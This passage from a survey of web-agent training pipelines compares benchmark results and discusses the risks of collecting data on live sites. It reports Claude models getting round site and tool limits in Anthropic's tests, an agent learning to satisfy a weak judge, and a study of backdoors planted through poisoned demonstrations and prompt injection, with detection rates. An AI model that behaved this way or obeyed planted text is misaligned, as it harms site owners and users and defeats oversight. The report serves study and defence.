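SynthAgent's student completed 95 of 300 tasks according to GPT-4.1, 70 according to WebJudge and 47 according to GPT-5.1. Its gain over the untrained model is 14.8 percentage points with GPT-4.1 as judge and 3.9 with WebJudge. These gains are approximate because the untrained model's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of tasks.

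All three judges rank SynthAgent's data above the other synthetic data, but only the GPT-4.1 judge scores the student above GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 was also the teacher, so its scores may be biased toward an agent that works the way it does.

Other test conditions can matter as much as the judge. In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) list Gemini 3 Flash at 34.8% on Online-Mind2Web with a limit of 30 steps and 44.8% with a limit of 100. They tested their own agents through a paid browser service that solves CAPTCHAs, which reduces failures caused by blocked pages. Google's computer-use agent scores 57.3% in their table and 69.0% in the table by Tang and colleagues, a difference of 35 tasks.

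### Learning from attempts

The main alternative to imitating demonstrations is reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks itself, a program or judge rewards the outcome, and training makes the actions from better attempts more likely. Yang and colleagues describe three well-known systems that work this way. WebRL and WebAgent-R1 both train text-based agents on self-hosted sites, but WebRL uses a trained judge to assign rewards, while WebAgent-R1 uses fixed rules. Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE) trains agents that use screenshots on live sites, with a general-purpose model as the judge.

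In a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, the agent makes several attempts at the same task. Attempt i then receives the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

where R is the reward. If one of four attempts at the fax machine task succeeds, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58, so training makes the first attempt's actions more likely and the others' less likely. Supervised fine-tuning has no such way to use a failure.

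If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from them. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time gets both successes and failures in only 4% of groups of four, compared with 59% for an agent that succeeds 20% of the time. Reinforcement learning is therefore slow for a model that can barely do the tasks, and demonstrations can supply the initial skill it needs.

Feng and colleagues compare training methods for Llama-3.1-8B on WebArena-Lite without the map site. The scores are consistent with a total of 129 tasks. The model scored 7.8% without training, 14.9% after imitation, 40.9% after training on its own successful attempts, and 45.8% with WebRL. The imitation score is doubtful because the results for individual sites average only about 12%. The two highest scores are far above 14.9% and differ by only six tasks.

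Feng and colleagues' own method, SCOPE, reached 54.3%. A helper model divides each of the student model's failed attempts into segments and saves those that achieved something, such as reaching the order page. On the next attempt, the software replays a chain of these segments to return to a promising page, and the student continues from there with notes on what went wrong. Once the chain completes the task, it becomes a synthetic demonstration that the student learns to imitate with the ordinary supervised loss.

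PAE also trains on the agent's own successful attempts, so the two approaches differ less than their names suggest. Whether the data come from the student or from a teacher may matter more. On WebVoyager, Murty and colleagues list PAE's 34-billion-parameter agent at 33.0%, slightly below the 35.2% of NNetNav's much smaller student. That student had demonstrations from the same live sites, so imitation could still compete there.

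### Demonstrations as a first stage

Yang and colleagues give the clearest evidence on combining demonstrations with reinforcement learning. Their teacher model, Qwen3-VL-235B, attempted each of 15,601 tasks four times, and GPT-4.1 judged the results. The researchers selected 412 short, successful trajectories on 70 websites and used them to train Qwen3-VL-4B. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 2,200 live-site tasks. Its average score on WebVoyager, Online-Mind2Web and DeepShop rose from 39.3% to 52.0% after training on the demonstrations and to 68.4% after reinforcement learning, compared with 62.3% for the teacher.

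*RMSWeb* (2026) also has a supervised stage followed by reinforcement learning. These are the scores on Online-Mind2Web:

| Agent | After supervised stage (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 4B | 47.0 | 67.0 | 20.0 |
| Yang and colleagues, 8B | 54.0 | 67.0 | 13.0 |
| *RMSWeb*, 8B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 7.0 |
| *RMSWeb*, 32B | 66.1 | 68.1 | 2.0 |

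Reinforcement learning adds less as the first stage gets stronger, and all four agents' final scores are within two points of each other. These results are hard to interpret because the software and judges differed, but reinforcement learning doesn't always add 20 points.

Training on demonstrations first still matters. When Yang and colleagues skipped this stage and started reinforcement learning from the untrained 4B model, it scored about ten points lower on Online-Mind2Web throughout training than the model that had trained on demonstrations. On the hardest tasks, it gained only 2.3 points, compared with 22.3 for the other model.

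More demonstrations didn't help, however. A model that started with 1,900 trajectories improved quickly and then levelled off below the one that started with 412. Yang and colleagues suspect that heavy imitation makes a model's behavior harder to change. The larger set was also less carefully selected, so its lower quality could be the reason instead.

The main reinforcement learning run took about 54,000 attempts on live websites, around 300 hours of computing on high-end GPUs, and $545.50 in fees for the judge. The agent's performance depended on the quality of the judge. When the judge was an 8-billion-parameter model with no training in judging, the agent earned higher rewards during training but completed fewer test tasks, because it had learned to satisfy the judge. A model of the same size trained on GPT-4.1's verdicts worked about as well as GPT-4.1.

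Some researchers still use only supervised training, including Lù and Reddy, and Tang and colleagues, whose best student model reached 38.0% on Online-Mind2Web in August 2026. But the agents in the table above score far higher, and for the 4B agent, reinforcement learning contributed more than the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning also depends on the same kind of pipeline for its tasks. Yang and colleagues drew theirs from the WebGym collection, which includes tasks from PAE and InSTA.

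### Compared with frontier agents

On WebArena, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 53.8% of Lù and Reddy's 381 test tasks without special training, 12 points more than their student model. OpAgent, a system of several cooperating agents, has reached 71.6% on the full benchmark. The gap is much wider on the long office tasks of WorkArena++ L2, where the student completed 9.7% and the benchmark's leaderboard lists GPT-5 at 69.4%.

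Small agents compare better with larger models on live sites when they are also trained with reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues' 4B agent scored 67.0% on Online-Mind2Web, ahead of GPT-5 (57.7%) and OpenAI's computer-use agent (58.3%), even though it was limited to 30 steps and they were allowed 100. The larger models' scores come from an earlier paper, so differences in the browser service may explain some of the lead. On WebVoyager, however, GPT-5 scored 90.6% and the 4B agent 74.1%.

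GPT-5 is also no longer the right system to compare against. Tang and colleagues list the commercial agent Navigator at 78.7% on Online-Mind2Web, and the GPT-5.4 system that Microsoft uses as a teacher in *Fara-1.5* scores 83%.

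## What can go wrong when data are collected on live websites?

Collecting demonstrations on live websites affects people who have no part in the research. An agent may send a real message to a company by mistake, or use a site whose owner doesn't want it there. Anyone who writes a page that the agent reads can also influence what the student model learns from the demonstrations.

### Forms, posts and traffic

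Murty and colleagues say the risks of exploring live websites include overloading them and interacting with them in unintended ways. For NNetNav, they ran at most ten agents in parallel, made each one wait half a second between actions, and prohibited logging in and submitting content. They also advise anyone who uses the method to monitor the agents closely.

Ten agents with a half-second delay between actions could perform 10 / 0.5 = 20 actions per second if the model and the pages responded instantly. In practice the model is the bottleneck. If each action takes five seconds, the ten agents perform about two per second, which is a negligible load for Amazon or the BBC but might be noticeable for a small shop. The total still adds up, because after exploring, the pipeline attempted each instruction twice more and kept the best of the three trajectories. For the 5,577 demonstrations from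 live sites, that means about 11,000 further attempts, or more than 700 per site.

Other pipelines send less traffic to each site. BrowserForge used one task per site, so each site received roughly the traffic of a single visitor. But nobody can check beforehand what the buttons do on 200,000 sites.

A ban on submitting content is harder to enforce than a rate limit, because a search box and a complaint form both consist of a text field and a button, and an agent has to submit searches to do almost anything. InSTA tries to prevent harm when it writes tasks, by screening out unsuitable sites and ruling out tasks that would change anything. But an agent can still do harm while attempting a harmless task. *AutoSurfer*'s explorer, for example, edited a post and added comments on the way to a task that only involved reading them. The forum was a private copy, but on a public one, these changes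 would have affected other people.

FaraGen checks every step, and at a critical point, such as just before a purchase or a post, its software allows the agent only to stop. This restriction is stronger than an instruction in a prompt because the agent can't ignore it. FaraGen still relies on a model to recognise critical points.

### When an agent works around the limits

Evidence of how capable models behave on real sites comes from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). As the title indicates, the incidents occurred in the company's own tests and internal use of its Claude models, not in any of the pipelines described here. Anthropic groups them into four categories:

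- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get past limits in its tool for fetching pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company describes the real-world impact as minimal and considers the behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September.

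The link-shortening cases are relevant to data collection because a pipeline might well enforce its rules through the browsing tool. Anthropic gives few details, partly to protect the organisations involved. But a pipeline that blocks certain addresses would let a shortened link through if it checked only the address the agent entered and not where the link led. An explorer that can only click, type and scroll has fewer ways around a restriction than an agent that can run code, but it can still submit a form.

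Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. According to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), the suspension applies to all of these evaluations until the company can guarantee control of its agents. Collecting data on live sites carries much the same risks, usually with far more attempts and less supervision of each one.

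### Content planted for the agent to find

A web agent can mistake text on a page for instructions from its user. Deliberately planting such text is an attack called prompt injection. If the teacher follows planted text during data collection, the software records its actions, and the student can learn to do the same.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, studied whether this could implant a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when a certain trigger is present. With t for the trigger and o for the observation, the trained policy is

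π(o) = π_harmful(o) if o contains t, and π_normal(o) otherwise

They first tested the simpler case of an attacker who supplies part of the training data directly. They started with about 45,000 training examples from NNetNav's WebArena data and added examples in which the agent sends the user's goal to an outside server. They then tested the trained models on WebArena-Lite with the trigger present.

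When 454 of the examples it was trained on, or 1% of the data, were poisoned, the agent leaked the information in 99.1% of tasks. The smallest number of poisoned examples that had any effect was 225, about 0.5% of the data. The poisoned models completed about as many tasks as models trained on clean data, so a team that looked only at the success rate would have no reason to suspect poisoning.

In the second case, the attacker has no access to the dataset and controls only some of the content that the teacher encounters. Boisvert and colleagues reproduced NNetNav's collection method, using Llama-3.1-70B in every role, and planted instructions in pages visited during collection. Of the roughly 54,000 resulting training examples, 1,242 (2.3%) were poisoned. A Llama-3.1-8B student trained on this dataset improved from 0.6% to 16.3% on ordinary tasks, but it also obeyed the planted instructions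 91.7% of the time.

The untrained student already followed the same instructions 41% of the time, so training added about 51 percentage points. The test used the same planted text as the training data, so it shows that a student can learn to obey a particular text it may meet again, for example on a return visit to the same site. It does not show that the student would obey any text an attacker might write.

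The experiment also makes the attack easier than it would be in most live collection. An attacker who controls one small site would supply only one or two trajectories to a pipeline like BrowserForge, far fewer than the experiment's 225 examples. NNetNav's live data are more concentrated, with about 370 demonstrations per site. Its sites are large and well run, but users write much of the content on some of them, such as Amazon's product reviews and GitHub's code repositories.

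### What the filters notice

The 1,242 poisoned examples had already passed NNetNav's own checks. NNetNav's judge works from descriptions of how the page changed, and sending data to another server doesn't have to change the page. A judge that checks screenshots for side effects could miss the leak for the same reason. A step grader like WebSTAR's is more likely to catch it, because it scores each action on whether it helps with the task, and leaking data doesn't help.

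Boisvert and colleagues also ran the data through four guardrail models, which are trained to recognise harmful content. The table gives the share of poisoned and clean web examples that each model flagged.

| Guardrail model | Directly poisoned (%) | Clean, same test (%) | Poisoned through pages (%) | Clean, same test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
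| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5 | 9.3 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| AprielGuard | 3.2 | 0.6 | 69.3 | 0.0 |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged clean examples about as often as poisoned ones, so its warnings were almost useless for telling them apart. Only AprielGuard did well, and only when the recording contained the planted instructions themselves. In the directly supplied data, the triggers looked harmless, and AprielGuard missed nearly all of them.

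Even a 69.3% detection rate would leave about 380 poisoned examples (the paper gives 372). Boisvert and colleagues conclude that this is enough for an attack because it exceeds the 225 from their first experiment. This is plausible, but that experiment used a different trigger, and 225 was only the point at which the attack began to work. AprielGuard had no false alarms in this test, so there is little reason not to use it.

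Removing a backdoor after training is harder. A model trained on data that was 25% poisoned still leaked information in every WebArena task after further training on clean NNetNav data. A detector that examines changes in a model's weights caught all the attacks but also flagged every harmless WebArena task.

Reinforcement learning didn't stop the attack either, which matters because the best small agents are trained on demonstrations first and then with reinforcement learning. On τ-Bench, the simulated customer service job, three rounds of it raised a poisoned model's task success from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the attack still worked 99.6% of the time. The training tasks didn't contain the trigger, so the harmful behaviour never appeared and couldn't be penalised. Even if it had appeared, a reward for finishing the task wouldn't penalise an agent that finished it and also leaked data.

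Records of where data came from are another safeguard. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, covers signatures, dataset documentation and records of a dataset's history. It concludes that these improve transparency but can't establish that a model behaves safely. Still, if a site used for synthetic demonstrations turned out to be malicious, a team that had saved the address of every page could remove that site's examples and train again.

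Tutorials deserve particular care because AgentTrek's teacher is supposed to follow them, so a tutorial's author can influence it without tricking it into abandoning its task. This influence needn't be malicious. A travel company's guide to finding cheap flights will probably begin on the company's own site, and a student trained on many such guides could learn to prefer that site. No guardrail model would flag this, because no single example is harmful. Murty and colleagues warn more generally that training on live sites can reinforce biases in web content, and they recommend checking for these biases before deploying the agent.

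### Whose permission?

Copying a tutorial, operating a website and acting in someone's account raise different questions of permission. wikiHow publishes its articles under a Creative Commons licence that allows noncommercial use and adaptation, provided that the source is credited and the adapted version carries the same licence. Synatra's programs are adaptations of these articles in the everyday sense, but it is much less clear whether the licence's conditions extend to a model trained on those programs. This question matters more for a company that sells an agent than for a university. AgentTrek's tutorials come from a general archive of web text, so they have no common licence.

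Many websites also forbid automated access in their terms of use. In the United States, breaking these terms doesn't necessarily break the law on computer access. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, a federal appeals court held in 2022 that collecting public LinkedIn profiles probably didn't violate the main federal law against unauthorised access. Later that year, a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case concerned software that read pages, whereas a web agent also clicks buttons and fills in forms.

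In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose agent can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Perplexity argues that the customer's permission is enough, while Amazon argues that the agent also needs the shop's permission and should identify itself. A team collecting training data couldn't rely on Perplexity's argument, because the team invents its tasks and no customer has asked for anything. But most of these pipelines stay out of private accounts, which are central to Amazon's complaint.

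Websites can turn software away by blocking it or showing a CAPTCHA. Explorer's agent stops at such a barrier. OpenWebRL used a service that solves CAPTCHAs, even though a CAPTCHA is a fairly clear sign that the site's owner doesn't want software on the page.

### Working on copies instead

Self-hosted sites avoid most of these problems. The agent can post, buy and delete freely, and a reset undoes everything. Of the six pipelines that Lù and Reddy compare, only two, Go-Browse and their own, run entirely on WebArena's self-hosted sites.

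Copies of websites can also contain planted text. *Malice in Agentland* ran its web experiments on WebArena's sites, and a copy filled with posts from a real forum could include text that someone planted there. But researchers need to search a copy only once to know what is in it, whereas a live page may change before the next visit.

Training on copies of websites instead of the live sites seems to reduce performance moderately. On WebVoyager, NNetNav's student completed about 40 fewer of the 557 tasks when trained on copies. Lù and Reddy's students, including the smaller ones, improved on WorkArena's unfamiliar platform after training on copies. A student with 4 billion parameters gained 11.2 points on the easiest level, but one with 2 billion gained only 2.5. None of their five benchmarks uses public websites, so these gains show that skills transfer to unfamiliar software, but not how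 well the students would handle pop-ups, advertisements and recently changed pages.

Learned simulators carry even less risk while the agent is working. But WebWorld's simulator was trained partly on pages from live sites, so the questions about permission and planted text still apply to its training data.

Teams can also divide the work by risk, using live sites for searching and reading and copies of sites for the logins, posts and purchases that live collection has to avoid. Searching and reading on live sites seldom changes anything and gives the student variety. NNetNav's mixture comes close to this division, and *Fara-1.5* adopts it deliberately with its replica sites. The labour of building and checking the copies limits this approach.
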